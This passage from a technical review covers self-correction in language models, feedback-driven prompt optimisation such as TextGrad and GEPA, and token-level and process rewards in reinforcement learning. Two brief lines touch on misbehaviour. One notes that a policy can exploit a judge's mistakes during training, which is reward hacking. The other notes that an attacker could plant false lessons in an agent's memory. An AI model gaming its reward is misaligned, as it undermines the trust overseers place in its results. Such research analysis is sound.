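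Models can also succeed when they have reliable outside information, such as from a code interpreter, a search engine or a proof checker. The third condition is extensive fine-tuning on feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples. In all three situations the model has better critiques to work with. Kamoi and colleagues conclude that models can generally use reliable feedback and that the main difficulty is producing it, which agrees with the hand analysis of Self-Refine's failures.

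They also set standards for a fair test. The first answer should come from the best available prompt, and the model should have the same tools for it as for the revision where possible. A model that may search the web only while revising will look better at self-correction than it is, because it could have searched before answering. A code interpreter can be limited to revision, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program. By these standards, Reflexion's game and programming experiments are fair tests of revision with outside help, but its HotPotQA experiment is unrealistic because it uses the correct answers, which no deployed system has.

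That last judgement is right if the aim is to find out what a model can notice on its own. But the HotPotQA experiment is closer to real use than Kamoi and colleagues suggest if the aim is to test how well a model uses a verdict on its answer. Chatbot users often know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, and they can tell the model so.

### Evidence from newer models

Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model may notice and fix a mistake while reasoning, before anyone asks for a revision. Kamoi and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 as an early example. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that prompting newer models to revise their answers can still help on easily checked problems, but adds little for the strongest models.

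The most detailed results come from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models without tools, answer keys or human feedback. One benchmark was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge.

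The table gives accuracy before and after revision, with the rates $f$ and $s$ calculated from the researchers' counts of changed answers. All figures are percentages. For Gemini Pro, the SAT result comes from Gemini 3 Pro Preview and the HLE result from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | SAT accuracy | Wrong fixed | Right spoiled | HLE accuracy | Wrong fixed | Right spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
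| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 50 | 6 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 10 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 74 | 0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 68 | 1 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 17 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 58 | 1 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 19 | 52 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 100 | 0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

The SAT results support Kamoi and colleagues' first condition. All five models fixed at least half of their errors and changed few or none of their right answers to wrong ones. But these gains are not clear evidence for verbal feedback, because each model was asked to look again and revise, without a separate written critique.

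On HLE, where the model did write a critique, only DeepSeek and Flash Lite made statistically significant gains. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had few right answers to begin with. That rise is weak evidence that the model recognised its mistakes, because random guessing would score 12.5% on questions with eight options.

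The results for Gemini Pro are the most relevant to the question about reasoning models. Revision raised its accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3% on one part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and from 84.0% to 85.1% on the other. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning, or may have less room to improve. Across BBEH's tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Two language models rated how easy the answers were to verify, so this figure is only a rough indication.

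Revision can also lower performance when there is no clear right answer. In Codenames, a word game in which one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns. Its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89, while the other four models improved.

Reinforcement learning can train self-correction directly. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) uses GRPO both to train a model's first answers and to reward it for correcting them. Models that were only prompted to reconsider became less accurate in every comparison, and often changed right answers to wrong ones. The trained models did much better. These results support the idea that training can teach self-correction, but they don't show that training on ordinary reasoning problems is enough to teach it.

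In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), GRPO failed to teach self-correction in Korean to models that reasoned poorly in the language, which suggests that the training depends on existing reasoning ability. The test gave the models only their own failed solutions to 200 maths problems to correct, so it did not measure how often they would have changed right answers to wrong ones.

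Small models may have trouble correcting their mistakes even when given the correct answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested self-correction with the answer supplied, reasoning that a model that can't fix its working with this help is unlikely to do so without it. Longer corrections tended to be less accurate, in reasoning models as well as ordinary ones. Length may not be the cause, since harder problems could lead to both longer corrections and more errors.

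Self-correction is more promising for style and safety. Huang and colleagues note that models are better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than at finding a flaw in an argument. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance stabilises over repeated rounds, and attributes this to falling uncertainty in the model. However, a model can also become more certain of a mistake, so a stable result may still be wrong.

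### What persists afterwards

Self-Refine keeps nothing after it returns its output, unless someone saves the critique. Reflexion keeps a memory of up to three lessons for AlfWorld and HotPotQA and one for programming. Deleting that text returns the agent to its original behaviour. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a system for controlling household devices that also keeps up to three lessons and deletes the oldest first. The system evaluates every action instead of waiting for the end of an attempt, so a lesson can affect the rest of the same task.

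Tayal and colleagues describe other systems that keep a larger memory, including ExpeL, which extracts general rules from successes and failures, and Voyager, which builds a library of skills as executable code. With a larger memory, however, the software has to find the relevant lesson, a wrong or outdated lesson can cause the same mistake repeatedly, and an attacker might insert a false one. Developers can make improvements more lasting by training a model to write better reflections, or by using feedback to optimise the prompt that every task shares.

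### The cost compared with voting

A Self-Refine loop with $k$ rewrites takes $2k+2$ model calls: one draft, $k$ rewrites and $k+1$ critiques. Four rewrites take ten calls, or nine if the software skips the last critique. Later calls also use more compute because the history grows. Reflexion can take many more calls, since each attempt at a game may involve dozens of actions. Twelve AlfWorld trials of 30 actions each would need 360 calls for the actions alone.

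The same model calls could produce independent answers instead. In self-consistency, the model answers a question several times and the software chooses the most common answer. Huang and colleagues found that this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three. A round of self-correction also takes three calls, but it lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 75.1%. The two experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5, but their starting scores differed by only 0.8 points, which is too little to explain the gap.

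Voting also did better than debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. Voting scored 85.3% with six answers and 88.2% with nine, while debate scored 83.2% and 83.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that debate works mainly as an indirect form of voting. Tayal and colleagues report that current debate methods don't consistently beat simpler single-model approaches.

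Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and it fails if the model's most common answer is wrong. Five summaries of the library minutes would probably all be worded differently, so a person or a judge would have to choose between them. Refinement may be more useful for this kind of open-ended task. When Madaan and colleagues compared one refined output from ChatGPT with four unrefined samples, human judges preferred the refined one to all four. The comparison was uneven, though, because the refinement loop could use more than twice as many calls.

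The experiments on newer models do not show whether revising an answer is a better use of compute than generating several independently. Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with a single first answer, not with a vote among several. Their SAT results show that a second pass can help, but three independent attempts, each checked against the formula, might have done as well.

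## Can feedback improve a system by rewriting its prompt?

In prompt optimisation, a language model uses critiques of a system's answers to many examples to rewrite the system's instructions. The new instructions apply to every later input, whereas Self-Refine revises a single answer, and the model's weights stay the same. This method has brought large gains on tasks where the original prompt left out something useful. It achieved almost nothing on logic puzzles that a small model could rarely solve, though training the model's weights worked well on them.

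### Two failures and one edit

Suppose a town council's software summarises committee minutes with the prompt "Summarise these minutes in three sentences." A test on a few sets of minutes turns up two failures:

- The library committee met on 12 May and began by approving the minutes of its March meeting. The summary puts the meeting in March. The critique is, "The meeting was in May. March was the previous meeting."
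- The parks committee discussed a new playground and postponed the vote. The summary reports that members approved it. The critique is, "The committee put off this decision."

A language model reads the prompt, the minutes, the summaries and the critiques, and writes a new prompt:

> Summarise these minutes in three sentences. Take the date from the heading, because the text may mention earlier meetings. Report a proposal as approved only if the minutes record a vote in favour.

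The software tests the new prompt on the same meeting minutes and on others it has held back, and keeps the prompt if the scores improve. The held-back minutes guard against edits such as "The meeting took place in May", which would correct the library summary but make most others wrong.

### Textual gradients

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) organises this process like the training of a neural network. One model call answers a question using the prompt, and another evaluates the answer. The software then works backwards. A model reads the evaluation and explains how the answer should change. Given that explanation, it then describes how the prompt should change, and a final call rewrites the prompt. The paper borrows the notation of the chain rule from calculus:

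$$\frac{\partial\,\text{evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{prompt}}=\frac{\partial\,\text{evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{answer}}\circ\frac{\partial\,\text{answer}}{\partial\,\text{prompt}}$$

Here $\partial\,\text{evaluation}/\partial\,\text{prompt}$ stands for a paragraph of advice written by a language model. When several examples each yield a paragraph, the software joins them, whereas numerical gradients would be added.

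In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote feedback and new prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5, using 12 batches of three examples. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school maths. Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan released Trace in 2024, a package that also uses text to imitate automatic differentiation and includes an optimiser called OptoPrime.

A real gradient measures how fast a loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes as each parameter in $\theta$ changes. If $\alpha$ is a small enough step size, moving against the gradient is certain to lower the loss unless the gradient is zero:

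$$\mathcal{L}(\theta-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L})\approx\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\alpha\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}\rVert^2$$

Unlike a numerical gradient, a critique of a prompt has no magnitude. There is also no step size to reduce, and the same model may produce a different critique on a second run. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor, and their software accepts a new prompt only if it does better on validation examples.

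Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether critiques behave like gradients. If they did, training on wrong answers should make the prompt worse. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators, and replaced the correct answers in the training feedback with wrong ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any task. Removing the answers altogether lowered accuracy only on the logic puzzles, and only when the software accepted every new prompt without validation.

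They suggest that the optimised prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or to avoid concluding "unknown", which a model can write without knowing the right answers. Asking a model to improve the prompt without showing it any examples also helped on two of the three tasks. But feedback on actual outputs worked better on the logic puzzles and the arithmetic, so the examples were useful. The tests could also have missed smaller effects. Each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a large drop in accuracy when the software accepted every new prompt, but only a 12% chance when it used validation, because those configurations had just five runs each.

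### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, describes a method for systems that may contain several prompts. A question-answering system might have one prompt for writing search queries and another for summarising the results. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates, each a complete set of prompts, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a candidate from the pool and runs it on three training examples.
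2. It records the execution trace, which includes each component's inputs, reasoning and outputs.
3. An evaluation function returns a score and a text, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements that the answer failed to meet.
4. A language model reads one component's prompt along with the traces and the feedback, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt. This is the mutation.
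5. If the new version scores higher on the same three examples, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the validation examples.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The edits can be specific. In a system that answers HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, one component reads a summary of the first search results and then writes a second query. Its original prompt was one line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version includes instructions to look for documents the first search missed. It also includes an instruction to search for information about the wider region if the question concerns that region but the summary only gives the population of a small parish.

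GEPA does not always mutate the candidate with the best average. The table shows invented scores for three prompts on three sets of minutes.

| Prompt | Library | Parks | Housing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a rule about dates | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B, with a rule about decisions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C, the original | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

GEPA first finds the best prompts for each set of minutes: A for the library, B for parks, and B and C for housing. It then removes C, because B is at least as good on every set and better on two. A and B form the Pareto front, meaning that no other candidate scores at least as high as either of them on every set and higher on at least one. GEPA picks between them at random, in proportion to the number of sets on which each has the top score, so it picks A a third of the time and B two thirds. A method that always chose B might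 never develop the rule about dates. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best candidate.

An optional step called Merge combines components from two successful lines of candidates. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by about one point but lowered Qwen3-8B's by more than two.

### Feedback Descent

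*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler search that works on any text, including prompts, drawings written as code, and chemical formulas. The software keeps the best version so far. A language model proposes a new one, and an evaluator picks the better of the two and explains why. The new version replaces the old one only if it wins, but the software adds every explanation to a history that the model reads before its next proposal.

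To compare two prompts, Feedback Descent sorts the training examples by which prompt answered them correctly. A model then proposes descriptions of the inputs on which the prompts differ, and a statistical test removes descriptions that the examples don't support. Feedback Descent scored higher than GEPA on two of four tasks with both Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 Mini. Its largest lead was 60.0 to 52.3 on HoVer, which requires finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. Its largest deficit was 85.7 to 94.5 on PUPA, which requires getting help from an outside model without revealing private information.

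Lee and colleagues also tested whether the explanations mattered in a task of designing molecules to bind to six proteins. The average score was 9.91 with full explanations and 8.17 when the model was told only whether the latest molecule was better. Shuffling the explanations between molecules lowered the score to 7.81, below the 8.13 from generating molecules independently and keeping the best. The explanations contained chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, so the higher score with full explanations reflects that extra information as well as the use of words. Prompts may also benefit less from explanations than the individual molecules optimised in this experiment.

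### Prompt rewriting against weight training

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, in 500 steps of 48, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example, including its evaluation. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, and the last two tasks test maths.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
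|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA outscored GRPO by about 6 points on average and used about a sixth of the rollouts. The paper's larger figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench and compares the rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt with all of GRPO's. The rollout counts also exclude the model calls GEPA makes for reflection.

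Most of GEPA's average lead over GRPO came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback identified the correct documents that the system had failed to find. GEPA's leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math were small, and GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025. GRPO received only a score, so the comparison cannot separate the value of GEPA's extra information from the value of rewriting prompts.

GRPO may also have been able to perform better, since it gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Most of the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original weights fixed. Training all the weights left a similar gap on a shorter version of HoVer, so LoRA is probably not the main reason for the gap.

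On GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights the researchers could not train, GEPA raised the average score by 12.2 points, TextGrad by 6.1 and Trace by 3.3. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points.

In February 2026, Song and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result. They compared Feedback Descent with GRPO and both versions of their own RLTF method, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the learner. In Knights and Knaves, the model had to work out from five people's statements who always lies and who always tells the truth. Scores for the writing tasks range from 1 to 10, and the other figures are the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

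| Task | Base model | Feedback Descent | GRPO | RLTF, self-distillation | RLTF, feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.373 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.385 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.415 | 0.526 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
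| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Prompt rewriting made no real difference on the puzzles and helped a little with maths. It beat GRPO and came close to RLTF on stories. Song and colleagues conclude that training the weights matters, but their story results show that whether it matters depends on the task.

### Why the results differ

No experiment has isolated the cause, so the explanations that follow are conjectures. The most plausible is that a new prompt can give a model information it lacks, but not a skill. Qwen3-8B could presumably write a good second search query once the prompt explained what the query was for. Llama could not make the deductions in Knights and Knaves, however clearly a prompt described them.

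Another result from Song and colleagues supports this. After reading a critique of its first attempt, the untrained Llama solved 11.9% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, up from 5.8%. Its scores on Binary Matrix and Shortest Path did not improve. Since critiques of its own answers helped so little, general instructions were unlikely to help much more.

The same idea could explain the improvement in the stories. Llama may already have been able to write what the judge preferred, and 20 training examples were enough to find a prompt that produced it. The lower score on WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing, suggests the improvement was narrow.

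Model strength probably matters too, but size alone cannot explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size. GEPA raised the score of the stronger GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME-2025 from 49.3% to 59.3%, so better prompts can help a capable enough model with hard maths.

Budgets and implementation also differed. Song and colleagues wrote their own version of Feedback Descent because no public code existed. They ran it for five rounds with 200 training puzzles and found that more examples made little difference. More rounds might have helped. Their RLTF training on Shortest Path ran for at least 616 steps with 256 first attempts per step, or about 158,000 attempts. That is more than six times as many as GRPO used in the GEPA study, and reinforcement learning may need that many before it outperforms a good prompt.

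Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, offer a theoretical reason why both results could be right. They consider a learner that has to find a hidden sequence of $L$ steps, with $|S|$ options for each. The difficulty grows in proportion to $|S|^L$ if the learner is told only whether the whole sequence is correct, to $|S|L$ if the feedback identifies the first wrong step, and to $L$ if the feedback also corrects that step. For five steps with ten options each, these expressions equal 100,000, 50 and 5. But the result assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and rule out the possibilities it contradicts. A strong model may come close to doing this on a search task, while Llama's second attempts suggest that it did not on the puzzles.

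Developers can also combine prompt optimisation with training. Soylu and colleagues paired it with fine-tuning in 2024, and Ziems and colleagues paired it with GRPO in 2025. If prompts mainly supply information and training mainly builds skill, the combination should help most on tasks where the model lacks both.

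## What is gained by saying which part of an answer is wrong?

In the analysis by Xu and colleagues, a learner that can interpret feedback learns much faster when the feedback identifies the first wrong step. PPO and GRPO receive the location of an error only as a number attached to a position in the text. Adding these numbers has improved training in several experiments, but the gains depend on how accurately the errors are located, usually by a separate model.

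### Rewards and returns

A reward for a sequence, an utterance or a segment arrives at the last token of that unit, while a token-level reward can arrive anywhere. A token's own reward is not what trains it. In its simplest form, the policy gradient weights each token by its return, which is the sum of the rewards at that token and at all later ones:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k$$

Later rewards count because early tokens affect what follows. A model that has written "The meeting took place in" will very likely name a month next.

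Suppose the faulty library summary has three sentences of ten tokens each, and "March" is token 19, just before the second full stop. The table shows the return at each token for three ways of giving feedback, with no discount for later rewards and no baseline.

| Reward | Tokens 1–10 | Tokens 11–18 | "March" (19) | Token 20 | Tokens 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final score of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
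| Sentence scores of +1, −1 and +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 on "March" | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The final score applies equally to every token, so it makes "March" more probable. The sentence scores single out the faulty sentence, but that sentence's return is 0 because the +1 for the third sentence cancels its own −1. Training on these scores would reinforce the two correct sentences and leave the probability of "March" unchanged.

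The penalty on "March" is the most precise feedback, but the ten correct tokens of the opening sentence still have the same return as the wrong word. Only the 11 tokens after "March" have returns that exclude the penalty. As with GRPO, the misplaced blame averages out over many summaries, but it slows learning.

### How a value function helps

PPO can use its value function's prediction as a baseline. Suppose the model writes the wrong month in a quarter of its summaries, regardless of how they begin. The expected return before the month is then −0.25. Subtracting this baseline from the return of −1 leaves −0.75 for each of the first 19 tokens, so the opening sentence is still penalized as much as "March".

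To narrow down the blame, PPO can compare the predictions before and after each token. If $V_t$ is the predicted return just before token $t$, the change is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

For the first 18 tokens, the prediction stays at −0.25 and $\delta_t$ is 0. At "March", the model receives the penalty and the predicted future reward drops to 0, so $\delta_{19}=-1+0+0.25=-0.75$. After that, every $\delta_t$ is 0 again. PPO usually combines these values into the advantage $A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\lambda^{k-t}\delta_k$. At $\lambda=0$, only "March" has a nonzero advantage, and at $\lambda=1$, each of the first 19 tokens has an advantage of −0.75. At $\lambda=0.95$, a token ten places before "March" has an advantage of −0.45.

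A perfect value function could locate the mistake from a final score alone. If correct summaries scored 1 and those with the wrong month scored 0.4, the predicted score would fall from 0.85 to 0.4 at "March". In practice, the network has to learn to predict this drop from examples, which is easier when the penalty arrives at the error than 11 tokens later. Located rewards should therefore help most when the value function is poor or, as in GRPO, absent.

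### Fine-Grained RLHF

The three reward models that Wu and colleagues trained on their annotators' marks give +1 or −1 for the relevance of each sub-sentence, +1 or −1 for the factuality of each sentence, and one score for the completeness of the answer. PPO then maximises a weighted sum of these rewards, with a KL penalty:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

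Reward model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments. Segment $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$ and receives the score $R_k(x,y,j)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, and $w_k$ is the weight given to reward model $k$.

The main experiment weighted relevance at 0.3, factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. If the library summary were relevant throughout but gave the wrong month in its second sentence, the first sentence would receive a reward of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and the second 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The third would receive 0.8 plus the completeness reward.

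The policy was T5-large, a small model that predates current chatbots, and it answered questions using supplied passages. For comparison, the same annotators ranked pairs of answers, and PPO trained another copy of the policy on a single reward model built from those preferences. Each kind of annotation took about six minutes per question, while writing an answer took 15.

The table gives the automatic results. The first two columns show the share of segments in which the reward models found no error.

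| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| PPO with one preference reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These figures favour Fine-Grained RLHF, which was trained on the same reward models. But human evaluators also found that its answers had fewer errors of both kinds than the preference-trained model's. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. On overall quality, they preferred its answers in 30.5% of comparisons and the other model's in 24.5%, with the rest tied.

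That lead is modest, and location may not be the cause. The preference reward model matched human choices 57.2% of the time, hardly better than chance, while the completeness model matched them 70.9% of the time. Annotators also agreed more often on particular errors than on which answer was better. Asking clearer questions could therefore have produced better rewards even without information about where the errors were.

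The separate rewards also showed that the goals conflicted. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer and copied heavily from the passages. Raising that reward's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers by a quarter and reduced the share of factual sentences from 81.6% to 76.0%.

The detoxification experiment is a cleaner test of location, because both versions use the same toxicity classifier. The sequence-level reward is 1 minus the toxicity $\tau(y)$ of the complete text. The sentence-level reward is the drop in toxicity after each new sentence, and these rewards add up to almost the same total:

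$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[\tau(y_{1:j-1})-\tau(y_{1:j})\big]=\tau(\text{start})-\tau(y)$$

Here $y_{1:j}$ is the text up to the end of sentence $j$, and $\tau(\text{start})$ is the toxicity before the model writes anything. For a given prompt, the two totals differ only by a constant, so the main difference is when the rewards arrive.

GPT-2 wrote four continuations of each prompt, and the highest toxicity among them averaged 0.192 before training. This average fell to 0.130 with the sequence-level reward and 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. The model trained with sentence-level rewards also learned faster and wrote more fluent text by the measure used. The texts had at most 48 tokens, so locating the toxicity can help even in short outputs. Sentence-level rewards required an additional call to the classifier for each sentence.

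### Text2Grad

Fine-Grained RLHF starts from labelled errors, whereas Text2Grad starts from a written critique. Its reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quotes the phrases that the critique praises or faults, and software finds them in the answer and assigns the token rewards of +1, −1 or 0. Wang and colleagues call the resulting update a "natural language gradient":

$$\nabla_{\text{NL}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

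where $d_t$ is the token's reward. This formula would penalise "March" without penalising the opening sentence. But the training algorithm is PPO, which replaces $d_t$ with an advantage calculated from later rewards and a value function, so the spreading of blame described above still applies.

Wang and colleagues argue that placing rewards at the part of the answer they concern makes feedback nearly three times as effective for early tokens. They compare a reward 20 tokens before the end with the same reward at the end. They assume that a reward's influence on an earlier token is multiplied by 0.95 for each step between them, so the earlier reward counts $0.95^{-20}\approx2.8$ times as much. Without this decay, the two rewards would count equally, as in the table of returns, where moving a penalty does not change its effect on tokens that come before both positions. The calculation also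 holds the value function constant, although a good one would reduce the difference.

The table compares Text2Grad with other ways of training similar 8-billion-parameter Llama models. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the same order in the model's summary. The code score is the average pass@1 on HumanEval, MBPP and harder versions of each. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench rate answers to open-ended questions. Step-level PPO gives a reward after each predefined part of the output.

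| Method | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Code (%) | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with one score | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 | 7.43 |
| Step-level PPO | 0.254 | 60.3 | – | – |
| ILF | 0.259 | 62.3 | 30.1 | 7.08 |
| Text2Grad without reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 | 7.49 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 | 7.58 |

Text2Grad scored highest on all four measures. Its ROUGE-L lead over PPO was 2.9 points, not the 6.7 given in the paper's text. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored 84.4% and PPO scored 82.7%. It also beat PPO on code, questions and summaries with Mistral-7B, another open model. Each training step took 9% to 11% longer than with PPO.

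In the version without reasoning, GPT-4o labelled phrases for the reward model's training data without first explaining what was good or bad about the answer. That version did worse than ordinary PPO on code and AlpacaEval, so marking phrases poorly can be worse than not marking them at all. Judges that reason before they score also have an advantage in other methods.

Annotating about 70% of a summary's tokens instead of 30% lowered ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.196, about the same as supervised fine-tuning. Many of the extra labels were on function words such as "the" and "of". Giving nouns and verbs larger rewards than other words in a phrase lowered the score from 0.291 to 0.237, and giving earlier tokens in the phrase larger rewards lowered it to 0.253. Human feedback converted into token rewards in the same way scored 0.286, almost as high as GPT-4o's feedback.

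The reward model's labels often differed from GPT-4o's. On summaries, it found 43% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and 58% of the tokens it marked were also marked by GPT-4o. On code, the figures were 71% and 84%, and on open-ended questions only 22% and 46%. Wang and colleagues consider missed errors less harmful than false labels, because a missed token receives no reward, while a false label pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

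### The text becomes numbers again

Text2Grad's policy never reads the critique, although the paper's title describes reinforcement learning from natural language feedback. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient does not involve "literal differentiation through text". From the critique "The meeting was in May, not March", the policy learns that "March" was bad, but not why it was bad or which month was right. A critique that said "Give the exact date instead of the month" could produce the same −1.

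Written explanations may still help earlier in the process. Text2Grad's ablation suggests that they help the annotator choose the right phrases, which would improve the reward model's training data but wouldn't mean that the policy learns from language. The comparison with PPO doesn't separate the effect of locating the feedback from the effect of a better reward model. A more direct test would add up Text2Grad's token rewards and give PPO the total at the end of each answer. Self-distillation can also provide token-level signals, without marked phrases.

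### Early evidence from reasoning steps

Mathematical solutions divide into steps more naturally than summaries do. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model scores each step. The difference matters because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared supervising the reasoning steps with supervising only the final answer on school maths problems. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Models trained on final answers alone got 16.6% of problems wrong, compared with 14.8% for models also trained to imitate human-written steps. In both cases, an outcome reward model chose among sampled solutions.

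The reasoning behind correct answers differed more. A model trained on final answers alone made at least one mistake in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the correct answer. The best method that used a process reward model during reinforcement learning made mistakes in 3.8%. These estimates are noisy. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters had to identify a mistake and rises to 22.8% if one was enough.

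The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed more closely with human labels for the steps. Reinforcement learning against such a model reduced the rate of faulty reasoning to 5.5%, without human labels for individual steps. Recognizing correct reasoning may have been the easiest way to predict a correct answer on this dataset, though Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may not carry over to other datasets.

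In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer benefit on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained a process reward model based on GPT-4 to predict these labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. When they picked the highest-scoring of many solutions to each of 500 competition problems, 78.2% of the answers were right. On 234 newer maths and science questions, the process model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

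Lightman and colleagues trained their large process-supervised and outcome-supervised models on different solutions, so they also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. The process labels stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution they added only the location of that mistake to the information an outcome label provided. Models trained with this extra information were better at selecting correct solutions at every amount of data tested.

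This is strong evidence that locating errors helps when training a judge. It doesn't show that the judge's scores improve a policy during reinforcement learning, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on those scores. A policy in training can find new solutions that exploit the judge's mistakes, which can't happen when the judge only chooses from a fixed set.

### Labelling steps without people

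Human step labels are expensive, so later methods estimate them automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a common approach in which a model completes a partial solution $N$ times. The score for its latest step is the share of completions whose answer $a_i$ matches the correct answer $a^*$:

$$q_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a^*)$$

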